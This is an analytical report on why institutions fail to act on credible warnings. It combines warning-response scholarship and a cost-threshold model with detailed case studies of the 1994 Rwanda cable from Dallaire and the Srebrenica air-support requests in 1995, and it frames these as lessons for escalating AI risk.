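# Why institutions fail to act on credible warnings, and what this means for AI risk escalation

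## What counts as a credible warning

Governments and international organisations often receive reports of a coming disaster and still fail to prevent it. Scholars of conflict prevention use the term "warning-response gap" for the distance between receiving a warning and taking action that could avert the harm. The best-known cases concern atrocity crimes (genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and, in most lists, ethnic cleansing). Decades of work on forecasting have not closed the gap. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response*, even robust early warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

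Companies that build AI now face a version of the same problem. Their staff and monitoring software, as well as outside evaluators, detect danger signals, which are observations that suggest a model or someone using it may cause serious harm. Someone then has to decide what to do, often quickly and with limited evidence.

A credible warning is a specific report of coming harm from a source whose access or record makes the report worth checking, given what people knew at the time. A report can be worth checking without being convincing, so a credible warning can turn out to be wrong. A remark that a situation is deteriorating is too vague to count, because it is true of many places in most years. The most famous candidate is the cable that the UN's force commander in Rwanda sent to New York on 11 January 1994, which relayed an informant's account of preparations for killing.

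A warning also differs from a sign. Proctor (2024) defines warning as explicit communication intended to produce an informed response. A photograph of lorries near a border is a sign; it becomes part of a warning when an analyst tells a minister what the lorries are for. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, write that warnings combine, in varying proportions, claims about knowledge (what is going to happen), relevance (why the recipient should care) and action (what the recipient could do). In an essay for Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022), *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention*, De Franco argues that people who treat warning as a transfer of information, or as a list of indicators, warn badly because they are really trying to persuade someone whose long-standing beliefs may contradict the warning.

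Arguments about particular disasters stay unresolved without an agreed definition of a credible warning. Researchers often dispute whether anyone gave early warning, and *Early Warning of Armed Conflict*, a study of the UN's record, attributes this to people applying different standards for what counts as a warning.

### Five steps from sign to action

A warning can prevent harm only if people complete five steps. Someone notices the sign, and someone escalates it by passing it to a person with more authority to act. That person believes the warning, decides on a response, and gets others to carry it out. This scheme closely resembles older ones. *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) criticised the field for working on better prediction while neglecting the conditions under which policymakers notice, accept, prioritise and respond to warnings. *Beyond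 the binary* (Ikani, 2025) groups everything under analysis, communication and political reception.

Warnings have failed at each of these points. *Early Warning of Armed Conflict* recounts that UN observers in Iraq in 1990 could see substantial preparations for an attack on Kuwait, yet the invasion still caught the UN unaware. This was a failure to notice, or at least to understand, what the observers could see.

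Ikani describes a warning as passing through a series of units, any one of which can block it. Passing it on also takes time, and a delay can be as harmful as a block. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may have been too late for effective military action. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz calls this problem diminishing returns. Because defences take time to mobilise, even a perfect warning that reaches the right people helps very little after some critical point.

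Whether people believe a warning depends heavily on what they think of its source. The United States repeatedly warned its allies before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave overland. Ikani attributes much of the French and German doubt to the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier and to Washington's surprise at the fall of Kabul a few months before the invasion.

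Leaders can believe a warning, at least partly, and still make no decision. Israeli leaders received warning before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973. Ikani notes that they hesitated to mobilise because doing so would hurt the economy and might prompt Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

An institution acts on a warning, and so avoids a warning-response gap, if its response could prevent or reduce the harm, whether or not it does. The Biden administration fully accepted its own intelligence on Ukraine and responded to it, but Russia invaded anyway. Ikani counts this case as a warning success.

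Much of the literature uses a coarser split between failure to warn and failure to respond. In *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a recent collection of sixteen case studies, editors Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie call these Type A, where an intelligence service does not detect and communicate the threat, and Type B, where policymakers receive the warning and do not act. The distinction matters for reform because hiring more analysts will not help if analysts reported the threat clearly and a minister ignored them. Ikani observes that calling the whole process a failure can lead to scapegoating and misdirected reforms. But the two types can be hard to tell apart. A report that reaches a junior official but never gets to the minister could count as either, and Proctor (2025), reviewing the collection, finds several chapters where the type is debatable. Asking which of the five steps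 failed usually gives a clearer answer.

### Why recipients resist

Receptivity is a decision-maker's readiness to notice, believe and use a warning. The standard treatment, George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), names three influences on it: how strong the signal is against the background noise, what its recipients expect, and what they stand to gain or lose by recognising it.

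Before the Tet offensive, noise and expectations together weakened the warnings. On 30 January 1968, nearly 70,000 communist soldiers attacked more than a hundred South Vietnamese cities and towns. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, a 1984 study of Tet and the Iranian revolution, found that earlier intelligence had mentioned many of the places attacked, but an enormous flow of fragmentary and conflicting reports dulled the warnings. Officials also expected the enemy to attack bases and outposts and to concentrate its effort in the far north, and they had dismissed the possibility of an all-out general offensive. Agencies in Washington put the insurgency's base at about 600,000 people, while the embassy and the military in Saigon supported a figure of 300,000, partly because they could not accept that the communists could still recruit.

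The third influence in George and Holl's account is incentives, whereas noise and expectation affect perception. Their example is Korea in 1950. American officials had indications that North Korea might attack the South, but taking them seriously would have meant reopening a settled policy. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops the year before and had chosen not to commit itself to South Korea's defence. Recognising the signal would have obliged officials to act on it, and their reluctance to rethink the policy made the warning unwelcome while there was still time to use it. Within days of the invasion in June, President Truman reversed the policy and sent forces.

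George and Holl add that warning favours speed while decision-makers favour delay. Both positions are reasonable, since the person who warns wants a response while easier options remain, and the person who decides can see that the evidence will be better next week, that the crisis may fade, and that money and political credit used now will not be available for something else. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* likewise treats the analyst's choice between alerting a superior now and waiting to learn more as a decision under probability. But options can disappear while people wait for better evidence. Kitchens reports that senior American officials did not give Iran sufficient attention until October 1978, after more than a year of violent demonstrations, and that by then options that might have existed earlier were no longer promising.

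### When acting pays

A simple rule makes the trade-off explicit. Let p be the chance that the harm will come, e the share of it that action would avert, L the loss if it comes and nobody acts, and C the cost of acting. Action pays when

p × e × L > C

or, put as a threshold for the probability, when p is greater than C ÷ (e × L).

If C is 1 unit, L is 1,000 and e is 0.2, acting prevents a fifth of the damage and the threshold is 1 ÷ 200, or 0.5%. An institution that acted on 200 warnings, each with a 0.5% chance of being real, would spend 200 units and expect one warning to be real. Acting on that one would save 200 units, so the institution would break even. The other 199 would be false alarms, warnings of harm that would not have happened even without action. When the possible loss is very large, a well-run institution should therefore expect most of the warnings it acts on to be false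 alarms.

Delay can raise the threshold for action by reducing e, the share of the harm that can still be averted. If waiting a month cuts e from 0.2 to 0.05, the probability of harm needed to justify action rises from 0.5% to 2%. The estimated probability would then have to quadruple for the case for action to remain as strong as it was.

More troubling, the threshold for acting can be much higher for the institution than for the world. Suppose the institution bears all of C, in money, friction with a government or a postponed plan, but only 1% of L, because the people who would die are elsewhere and it would lose only some reputation and perhaps an official or two. Its private loss is then 10 units rather than 1,000, and its threshold is 1 ÷ (0.2 × 10), or 50%. For warnings with a probability between 0.5% and 50%, acting is worthwhile for the world but not for the institution. At p = 10%,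 for example, the expected benefit of acting is 20 units to everyone and 0.2 to the institution, while C is 1. If the institution's share of L fell to 0.5%, its threshold would reach 100%, and it would only break even by acting if the warning were certain.

Even honest, intelligent and caring officials in such an institution will ask for an amount of proof that looks unreasonable to anyone counting the whole loss, because they respond to the consequences they face themselves. More accurate forecasting helps only a little. Changing who bears the losses from inaction, or making action less burdensome, directly changes how much proof officials require.

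The numbers are illustrative. In real cases, nobody knows p to within half a per cent, and C includes more than the money spent. Meyer, Otto and colleagues list drawbacks that people arguing for prevention tend to neglect: a response can replace one risk with another, take resources from other problems, and create moral hazard, where the prospect of outside help encourages one side to take chances. The rule also assumes a single response, when there are usually several possible ones, each with its own C. Sending someone to look takes few resources, so if a confirmed report would lead to further action, it is worth doing even when the probability is far too low to justify an evacuation. A warning therefore only has to be worth checking to count as credible.

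### The case against easy blame

Many scholars argue that a paper trail before a disaster is usually not enough to conclude that people knew what was coming and did nothing.

In her classic study *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had plenty of material pointing to a Japanese attack in 1941, but also plenty pointing to other targets and dates. Nothing at the time distinguished the true signals from the rest. They stand out afterwards because people know which ones to look for.

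Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, went further and called intelligence failures inevitable. He argues that evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and the reforms that follow each failure fade. The usual remedies, such as devil's advocates, worst-case analysis and reorganisation, either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems as they solve old ones. In a passage that Kitchens quotes, Betts says that decision-makers make most of the crucial mistakes and that failure is "political and psychological more often than organizational". He sees much of this as a lasting dilemma with no cure. This is a serious objection to the idea that a better procedure could fix the problem, though a better procedure might still fail less often. One response, proposed in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, is for military planners to base their plans on ambiguous warning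 instead of clear warning.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an event was once its outcome is known. In *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter on Rwanda, Meyer and his co-authors reread the sources that other writers cite as early warnings of the genocide. Most contained no warning, and the sources gave a more ambiguous picture than writers who blame a lack of political will had claimed. Since some may still be real warnings, each has to be judged by its own date and wording, and a long list of alleged warnings proves little until someone has read them.

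Studying only failures can also mislead. If every disaster involved a sceptical official, scepticism may have contributed to the disasters, or officials may just be sceptical in general, including the many times they were right. Telling which is true requires comparison with cases that didn't end in disaster, and these are hard to find. Ikani points out that successes are less visible and often stay classified. A warning that prevents an attack may also look like a false alarm, because the attack never comes.

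Betts repeats an old story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year the worriers predicted war, every year he denied it, and he was "only wrong twice". He was right about 96% of the time, which is an excellent forecasting record but a terrible guide to action. The two wars he missed were the world wars, and two in 48 years is a chance of roughly 4% a year, eight times the threshold in the example above.

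### The cases and the UN bodies in them

This report starts with five atrocity cases: Rwanda in 1994, Srebrenica in 1995, Sri Lanka in 2009, Myanmar in 2017 and El Fasher, in Sudan, in 2024–25. In each, there were warnings before the worst of the killing, at least one recipient had some means to respond, and enough has since come out to trace how the information passed from one office to the next. These cases can show where warnings stop, but not how often institutions ignore them, because the selection criteria favour notorious failures. A group of warnings that did lead to action serves as a check on the five. The AI cases are from 2025 and 2026, and for each the public record shows some of what people knew and when.

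This report often refers to two parts of the United Nations, the Secretariat and the Security Council. The Secretariat is the UN's permanent staff, led by the Secretary-General. It manages peacekeeping missions, receives their reports and briefs the member states. It has no troops of its own, so member states lend the soldiers, and it cannot compel a government to do anything. The Security Council has fifteen member states. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and any of them can veto a substantive resolution; the other ten members serve two-year terms. The Council can impose binding sanctions and authorise force, and it normally sets a peacekeeping mission's mandate, meaning what the mission has formal authority to do. Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Council's attention any matter that he or she thinks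 may threaten international peace and security.

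## Rwanda, 1994: the cable of 11 January

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda organised the killing of some 800,000 people in about a hundred days. Most of the dead were from the Tutsi minority, and the rest included Hutu politicians and civilians who opposed the extremists. About 2,500 UN peacekeepers were in the country when the killing started. Three months earlier, their commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had cabled UN headquarters in New York about an informant who suspected that a militia meant to exterminate the Tutsi of Kigali, the capital.

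Much of the public record of how officials handled that cable comes from a United Nations inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former prime minister of Sweden, which reported in December 1999. Kofi Annan, who had headed the UN's peacekeeping department when it received the cable in 1994, commissioned the inquiry as Secretary-General. The three outsiders on the inquiry judged his conduct along with everyone else's and criticised him by name.

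### A mission planned for peace

The Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a Tutsi-led rebel army, invaded Rwanda from Uganda in 1990. In August 1993 it signed a peace agreement with the Hutu-dominated government at Arusha, Tanzania. The two sides agreed to share power in a transitional government and to invite a neutral international force. UN planners assumed that the peace would hold and, as the Carlsson inquiry found, made no preparations in case it failed.

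They had a reason to be less confident. A week after the signing, the UN published a report by Waly Bacre Ndiaye, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who had visited Rwanda in April. Ndiaye described massacres and wrote that the attackers had chosen their victims, overwhelmingly Tutsi, solely for their ethnicity. He discussed whether the word genocide applied but declined to decide. Dallaire led a reconnaissance team to Rwanda the month the report came out, apparently without knowing it existed. He later told the inquiry that he would have reconsidered the size of the force if he had read it. The Secretariat's human rights office and its peacekeeping department had not coordinated their work.

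Dallaire's team estimated that the mission needed 4,500 troops. Secretariat officials thought the Security Council would refuse that many. They were probably right, since the United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100 and France thought 1,000 would be enough. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked for 2,548.

The Council also narrowed what the troops could do. The Arusha agreement called for the force to track arms caches and help recover illegal weapons, and Boutros-Ghali proposed that it help with recovery. The Council left these tasks out when it created the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR) in October 1993. It told the mission to contribute to the security of Kigali "within a weapons-secure area established by the parties", and added the last four words during the drafting. People at the UN argued for months over what those words allowed.

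In November Dallaire sent New York draft rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force. Paragraph 17 would have required the mission to use all available means to stop ethnically or politically motivated crimes such as executions. New York never formally answered. Major-General Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser, told the inquiry that he had thought the draft was good but that headquarters had no procedure for approving it. There was also no default action, meaning an outcome that takes effect automatically if nobody decides by a deadline. Dallaire took the silence as approval, which the inquiry considered reasonable, but another senior officer in the mission thought the rules unrealistic and ignored them. On the morning of 7 April 1994 Dallaire telephoned New York to say that he might need force to save the prime minister. Iqbal Riza, Annan's deputy,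 told him that the troops must not fire until someone fired on them. About an hour later, Rwandan soldiers found the prime minister and shot her.

### The informant's account

Faustin Twagiramungu, an opposition politician whom the parties had chosen as the next prime minister, put Dallaire in touch with the informant, known as Jean-Pierre. He trained the Interahamwe, the militia of the ruling MRND party. UNAMIR officers met Jean-Pierre on 10 January, and Dallaire wrote to New York that night. Dallaire's *outgoing code cable* (1994) is dated 11 January, Kigali time, but it reached New York on the evening of the 10th, local time.

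Jean-Pierre said he had run a demonstration the previous Saturday that was meant to provoke Belgian peacekeepers. If the Belgians used force, the militia planned to kill some of them to guarantee that Belgium withdrew. He had 1,700 trained men scattered around Kigali in groups of 40. Since the UN arrived, his superiors had ordered him to register every Tutsi in the city. He suspected the purpose was to exterminate them, and he said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He could show the UN a cache of at least 135 weapons, and in return he wanted protection for himself, his wife and his children.

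Dallaire wrote that he intended to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance only on how to protect the informant, since his headquarters had no experience of that, and he headed the cable as a request for protection. Anyone who read only the heading would have thought it concerned one man's safety. He also wrote that he had doubts, because the informant's change of heart seemed sudden and the whole thing might be a trap, perhaps aimed at Twagiramungu.

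### Two replies from New York

Riza drafted the first answer, which went out the same evening in Annan's name. He asked for an assessment from Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the Secretary-General's special representative and Dallaire's civilian superior, and instructed UNAMIR to do nothing, not even reconnaissance, until New York gave clear guidance.

Booh-Booh replied that Twagiramungu had total confidence in the informant, and that the informant had only 24 to 48 hours before he had to hand out the weapons. He said Dallaire would rehearse the operation, use overwhelming force, and call it off at any sign of undue risk. In his second cable, Riza rejected the plan as clearly beyond the mandate. If Dallaire and Booh-Booh considered the informant absolutely reliable, they were to see President Juvénal Habyarimana, assume that he knew nothing of the militia's activities, and insist that he stop them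 and report back within 48 hours. They were also to inform the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. Riza wrote that the "overriding consideration" was to avoid anything that might lead to the use of force and unanticipated repercussions.

This was an odd assumption to make about Habyarimana. Dallaire had complained to him only a week earlier about weapons reaching his supporters, and Habyarimana had said then too that he knew nothing about it.

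On 12 January the president again denied all knowledge. He promised to investigate and suggested raising the matter with his party, the MRND. UNAMIR, following its orders, therefore took the informant's allegations to the man he was informing on, MRND president Mathieu Ngirumpatse, who also denied them. *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014) describes Ngirumpatse as the informant's political patron. The international tribunal for Rwanda later convicted Ngirumpatse of genocide.

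Booh-Booh reported the next day that the party president had seemed unnerved and was said to have ordered a faster distribution of weapons. He still thought the confrontation was a good idea because it might force the accused to look for other ways of undermining the peace. Dallaire told the tribunal in 2004 that the informant had confirmed the faster distribution on 13 January and had described party leaders trying to work out how the UN had learned so much. France Génocide Tutsi's *Annexe 46* reproduces this testimony. The ICTR appeal judgement of 2014 records the trial judges' finding that, at some point before April, Ngirumpatse and his colleagues urged militia leaders to hide weapons because they expected a UN search.

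Habyarimana never reported back. Riza's instructions also required that the information about the militia go to the Security Council if violence broke out in Kigali, but they required nothing if Habyarimana only missed the deadline. Violence followed, including killings in Kigali in February, but nobody told the Council about the cable.

### Who saw the cable

Dallaire had addressed the cable to Baril alone. Baril showed it to Annan, Riza and Hedi Annabi, who ran the peacekeeping department's Africa section. The two heads of the political affairs department told the Carlsson inquiry that they did not see it when it arrived. The Secretary-General's office routinely received all cables, and the inquiry found this one in the office's files, but Boutros-Ghali said nobody showed it to him until later. Annan and Riza did not brief him.

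On 14 January, Boutros-Ghali spoke by telephone to Habyarimana and told him that the UN trusted his leadership. Boutros-Ghali apparently did not know of the informant's allegations against the president's party. In December he had sent an official to warn Habyarimana about reports of planned killings of the opposition, but that was a different and smaller allegation.

*January 11, 1994, Cable of General Dallaire to UN Headquarters*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that Annan and Riza first said they had no memory of the cable and later said they received too much information to see its significance. The second explanation resembles Wohlstetter's argument about Pearl Harbor. It fits this cable badly, though it would be fair for many of the other messages that reached an office responsible for some 70,000 peacekeepers. The inquiry inferred from two very cautious replies, sent within about a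 day, that both men had understood the cable's importance.

A week before the cable, the Council had made its support for UNAMIR conditional on progress in the peace process. Its members then judged that progress without knowing of an alleged plan to exterminate one side's supposed supporters. They knew that security in Kigali was getting worse, and in February they issued a statement of deep concern about it, but a general deterioration is much easier to tolerate than a specific report that Tutsi names were being listed.

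Officials had one understandable reason for not telling the full Council. Rwanda had taken a seat on it in January, so anything they said there would reach the government whose party ran the militia. But this reason carries little weight, because they had ordered Dallaire to tell Rwanda's president anyway. When the Council discussed the inquiry in April 2000, the Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, argued that officials should have informed the other 14 members without delay (United Nations, 2000).

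### The requests that followed

Dallaire kept asking. He sent New York a long memorandum on 31 January, citing the Arusha clause on recovering illegal weapons, and on 2 February Booh-Booh joined him in requesting permission for raids. By then Booh-Booh was reporting nightly grenade attacks, assassination attempts and ethnic killings. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's list of the cables shows that on 3 February Dallaire also passed on a request from Rwanda's defence minister for help in cracking down on illegal weapons. That day New York limited UNAMIR to monitoring Rwandan efforts. Another request followed on 15 February, and New York refused it the next day.

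Annan argued that the Rwandan authorities were responsible for public security. Dallaire answered that neither the army nor the gendarmerie had the means to search for weapons on its own. Some of their members were also supplying the militia.

The reports from Kigali were alarming but mixed, which matters in judging what New York should have known. On 23 February Dallaire wrote of weapons distribution and death-squad target lists, and warned that any spark could have catastrophic consequences. The next day Booh-Booh wrote that the mission had no conclusive evidence of an ethnic motive behind the latest violence. On 2 March Dallaire told ambassadors that he doubted recent killings in Kigali were ethnic. Someone reading the whole file in order would have seen that the crisis was worsening, but that the mission's leaders gave conflicting assessments of whether the violence was ethnic.

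### Somalia, money and the threat to leave

The peacekeeping department made these decisions a few months after fighters in Somalia killed Pakistani and American soldiers serving in the UN-backed operation there. American support for UN missions dropped sharply. Major Brent Beardsley, Dallaire's aide, called the resulting caution in New York "Somalia syndrome", and Dobbs found that the department was under daily pressure from the United States and other permanent members to avoid a repeat. If peacekeepers had died in a failed raid, their deaths would have been traceable to Annan and Riza within hours, but it was much less clear that anyone would hold the two men responsible for a massacre that a raid might have prevented.

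The Council also wanted the mission to be cheap. Member states owed the UN over $1 billion for peacekeeping. The Council asked for savings when it created UNAMIR, and repeated the request in January and on 5 April, the day before the genocide began. UNAMIR requested 22 armoured personnel carriers but received eight, of which five were drivable. The Belgians, about 420 of them, were the only well-equipped contingent, though even they had recycled equipment and too few weapons.

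Boutros-Ghali pressured the Rwandan parties mainly by threatening to withdraw UNAMIR. He made the threat to Habyarimana on 14 January, and on 1 March he told the president's envoy that the mission could be gone in 15 days unless the politicians made progress. This could put pressure on a government that wanted the peacekeepers, but the informant had said that extremists were plotting to drive the Belgians out, and withdrawal would have given them something close to what they wanted. The Carlsson inquiry concluded that the strategy may have encouraged the obstruction it was supposed to end. Officials could have noticed the problem by reading the cable alongside the policy, even if they doubted some of the informant's claims.

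On 6 April unidentified attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali. The next day Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers. Within a week Belgium had decided to withdraw its troops and was lobbying for the whole mission to leave. The massacres were common knowledge by 21 April, when the Council voted unanimously to cut UNAMIR to about 270 people.

### Avoiding the word "genocide"

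Parties to the 1948 Genocide Convention undertake to prevent and punish genocide, so governments that used the word in April and May 1994 would have been pressed to explain what they were doing about it. On 30 April the Council issued a statement that quoted the convention's definition almost directly but left out the word "genocide". Boutros-Ghali used the word on American television on 4 May. In June the Council settled on "acts of genocide" after China objected to using "genocide" alone. The inquiry attributed such reluctance to a lack of will to act.

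The Genocide Convention imposed a looser legal duty than governments' avoidance of the word "genocide" suggests. The inquiry noted that the convention mainly requires states to pass national laws, and it described the special responsibility of Council members as arguably moral rather than explicit in the text. Yet the word worked as a threshold, a level of evidence or danger at which a rule requires an institution to act, and governments could stay below it by choosing a different word.

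The dispute over the word "genocide" cannot explain how the cable was handled, because nobody had to classify anything in January. Accepting the term later did not produce troops either. The Council authorised a force of 5,500 on 17 May and accepted "acts of genocide" on 8 June, but UNAMIR had only 550 troops by 25 July, when the killing was already over.

### The inquiry's verdict and Dallaire's objection

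Carlsson and his colleagues did not fault the decision to forbid the raid. They reasoned that the Council had deliberately weakened the mission's role in controlling weapons, and that the Secretariat was entitled to read the mandate cautiously. But they called it "incomprehensible" that officials did not do more with the information afterwards. In their view, the Secretariat should have kept up constant pressure on Habyarimana. Having decided that the mandate did not allow raids, it should also have told the Council that this was a dangerous weakness for the Council to fix. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone raised it with the Council. It also gave Dallaire some of the blame, for sending such a message only to Baril.

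The verdict separates the question of whether an official may act from the question of whether he should go to the people who can change the mandate. An official who says "this is beyond our mandate" can easily confuse the two. If he clearly may not act, it is more urgent that he go to those people.

Dallaire disagreed about the mandate. He told the tribunal in 2004 that he had known he was within it and was simply informing his superiors, and that they lost about two and a half months arguing afterwards. The Washington Times (2004) quoted him as saying he had received "clear orders" not to carry out the operations. In the cable, he announced the raid and did not ask permission for it, which supports his claim that he was informing his superiors.

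The drafting history favours UN headquarters' legal reading. The Council had seen a proposal for arms recovery and declined to adopt it, and an agreement between the Rwandan parties could not restore it. But the wording is less decisive than Annan's department suggested. "Established by the parties" describes who sets up the weapons-secure area, which the parties had done, but does not settle who may seize weapons inside it. A commander could defend either reading, which is one more reason the Council should have heard about the dispute.

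### How good was the informant?

Later research has made Jean-Pierre, whose full name was Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, look less impressive. Dobbs describes him as a former driver with a Tutsi mother and a Tutsi wife, whose bosses suspected him of selling the militia's weapons to Burundian rebels. He falsely claimed to have had commando training from the army. He offered to move guns from his home to the party headquarters so that a raid there would find more. After leaving the militia, he joined the RPF. A Belgian intelligence analyst dismissed him as an unreliable deserter, but the French embassy found his account plausible, though it could not rule out a plot to discredit the president.

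The tribunal's judges accepted that the army had armed and trained the Interahamwe from late 1993. They were not convinced that the purpose was to exterminate Tutsi rather than to prepare for renewed war with the RPF. They also doubted the order to register every Tutsi, because other evidence pointed to lists of suspected RPF collaborators. JURIST's *ICTR convicts former top Rwanda defense official of genocide but rejects conspiracy* (2008) reported that the court convicted Colonel Théoneste Bagosora of genocide but acquitted him and three other officers of conspiring to commit it. The acquittals are in tension with the Carlsson inquiry's unqualified statement that Hutu extremists planned the genocide, but they show only that prosecutors had not proved conspiracy against those four men.

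There were still good reasons to believe the warning. Turatsinze had the access he claimed. The ICTR appeal judges upheld a finding that he was a liaison between the militia and the party's leaders. His widow told investigators that he had spoken at home, in late 1993 or early 1994, of party plans for massacres. Much of his story was also easy to check. On the evening of 12 January he took a Senegalese peacekeeper into the MRND's headquarters and showed him about 50 rifles, and the next evening he led UN officers to three more stores, one with over 100. Within three days of the first meeting, these visits had confirmed a good deal of what he said about the weapons, though they did not prove a plan for extermination.

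The lists of Tutsi would have been better evidence. On 20 January UNAMIR told the informant that he would get no asylum. When officers later asked to see the lists, he replied, "Where is my security?" He disappeared in February. Protecting one family was probably the smallest thing anyone asked of the UN that winter, and when the UN refused, the mission lost its best chance of finding out whether he was telling the truth.

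### What a raid could have achieved

A raid would not have disarmed the killers. The inquiry considered 135 guns too few to determine the outcome, and US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The "Genocide Fax"* says the militia killed mostly with machetes and other simple weapons. Dallaire wanted to take the initiative. He believed a successful search would have tested his information, led to the arrest of some hardliners and disrupted the planners. The inquiry partly agreed, saying that New York's refusal signalled to the extremists that UNAMIR would not go after their weapons.

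A raid would also have been dangerous. The Belgians were responsible for Kigali and were the only troops equipped for such an operation, so they would probably have led it. If the informant was right, the militia wanted Belgian soldiers to use force in the city, which would give it a pretext for killing some of them. If he was lying, the raid might have been a trap set by someone else. Dallaire admitted to the tribunal that he had acted largely on instinct and uncorroborated information, and his mission had no proper intelligence unit to check it. A raid in January might have deterred the extremists, or it might have led the Belgians to withdraw three months earlier than they did.

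Going to the Council was safer and is harder to argue against, though it might still have achieved little. France and the United States, both permanent members, had heard the allegations through their ambassadors and did not press for a stronger mission. Dobbs argues that the Secretariat was ultimately carrying out the permanent members' wishes. But several smaller members later complained about the quality of the Secretariat's information, and some learned from non-governmental organisations that the killings amounted to genocide. On 13 April 1994 Nigeria, on behalf of the Council's non-aligned members, proposed strengthening UNAMIR. It had had one week since the plane crash to build support, and would have had three months if someone had told the Council about the cable in January.

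## Srebrenica, 1995: the chain of approvals for air support

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia that the Security Council had declared a "safe area", and killed about 8,000 Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) men and boys. A Dutch battalion of UN peacekeepers, Dutchbat, was based there. Over six days its commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Thom Karremans, repeatedly asked for NATO aircraft to attack the advancing Serbs. NATO dropped two bombs, about half an hour after the Serbs had raised their flag in the town.

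Annan, who still headed UN peacekeeping in 1995, later reconstructed the requests for air support in the UN's *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). The Dutch government asked the Netherlands Institute for War Documentation (NIOD) for an independent history, which Blom, de Graaff and colleagues (2002) published as *Srebrenica*.

### What "safe area" meant

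In April 1993 Serb commanders threatened to enter Srebrenica within two days unless it surrendered. The Security Council responded with a resolution demanding that everyone treat the town as a safe area, free from attack, but provided no means of enforcing the demand. The Secretariat told the UN Protection Force in Bosnia (UNPROFOR) that the resolution did not oblige it to protect the town militarily. UNPROFOR's commanders saw that the Serbs were far stronger and persuaded the Bosniaks to hand over weapons in return for a ceasefire and a UN presence.

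Resolution 836, in June 1993, extended the force's mandate to "deter attacks against the safe areas". Its drafters avoided the words "protect" and "defend". The resolution allowed peacekeepers to use force in response to bombardments and armed incursions, but only "acting in self-defence". If a tank drove into the town without threatening any peacekeepers, the clause on incursions seemed to permit them to fire, but the self-defence clause seemed to forbid it.

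Council members disagreed about what the resolution meant on the day they voted on it. Russia's representative said UN forces would stop any attack by all necessary means. The American representative said her government had "no illusions" about the resolution. Venezuela's representative abstained and predicted that the safe areas would not be safe.

UNPROFOR's commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks through strength. The Council approved a "light option" of 7,600, none of them for Srebrenica. This option relied on the presence of peacekeepers and the threat of air power to deter attacks.

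The local population had reason to expect UNPROFOR to defend the enclave. When the attack began, the Bosniak commander asked for his side's weapons back, and Karremans refused. One of Karremans's superiors later explained that defending the enclave was UNPROFOR's responsibility, "and not theirs". But in 1993 the Secretariat had told UNPROFOR that nobody expected it to be strong enough to repel an attack.

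### The dual key

Resolution 836 let member states use air power to support the peacekeepers, in close coordination with the Secretary-General and the force. NATO provided the aircraft. The UN and NATO both had to agree before a pilot could attack, an arrangement known as the dual key.

Within the UN, who could approve an attack from the air depended on its type. Close air support is limited self-defence against forces attacking peacekeepers, with controllers on the ground guiding the pilots. Air strikes are larger and can hit targets over a wide area. Yasushi Akashi, the special representative of Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, could approve close air support, but Boutros-Ghali had kept the authority over air strikes. On 11 July he offered to delegate it to Akashi, who declined.

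A request from Srebrenica for air support had to pass through three military headquarters. Dutchbat sent it to Tuzla, Tuzla passed it to UNPROFOR's Bosnian command in Sarajevo, and Sarajevo passed it to Zagreb, where the French general Bernard Janvier commanded all UN forces in the former Yugoslavia. Any of the three could stop it before it reached Akashi.

### The requests, 6 to 11 July

The Serbs attacked before dawn on 6 July. Early that afternoon, after a tank had hit one of Dutchbat's observation posts, Karremans asked for close air support. The headquarters in Tuzla approved the request. The commander in Sarajevo was on leave, and his Dutch chief of staff discouraged the request because Janvier allowed air power only as a last resort. Two Dutch officers in Zagreb apparently agreed with the chief of staff. The shelling stopped soon afterwards, which may have made the refusal look sensible.

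Nobody requested air support on 7 July, which was fairly quiet, but Karremans ended the day with an appeal for "assistance by all means: ground and air". His appeal does not seem to have reached the leadership in Zagreb.

On 8 July the Serbs fired on the same post and Karremans asked for air support again. The chief of staff in Sarajevo again discouraged him, preferring to withdraw the crew, and Zagreb again appears to have agreed. Both headquarters thought the Serbs wanted only some strategic ground in the south. Serb soldiers took the post that afternoon. As the crew drove away, a Bosniak fighter fatally shot one of them. Other crews then chose to go with the Serbs rather than risk the trip back to town. By the evening of 9 July the Serbs held 30 Dutch soldiers.

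Boutros-Ghali met Akashi, Janvier and other senior officials in Geneva on 8 July, and nobody mentioned the attack on Srebrenica. They learned how serious it was by telephone the next morning. Later that day an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no request for close air support. Annan calls this technically true, since Sarajevo had turned the requests down. Sarajevo had done so informally, over the telephone, which left the most senior officials believing that nobody had asked for air support.

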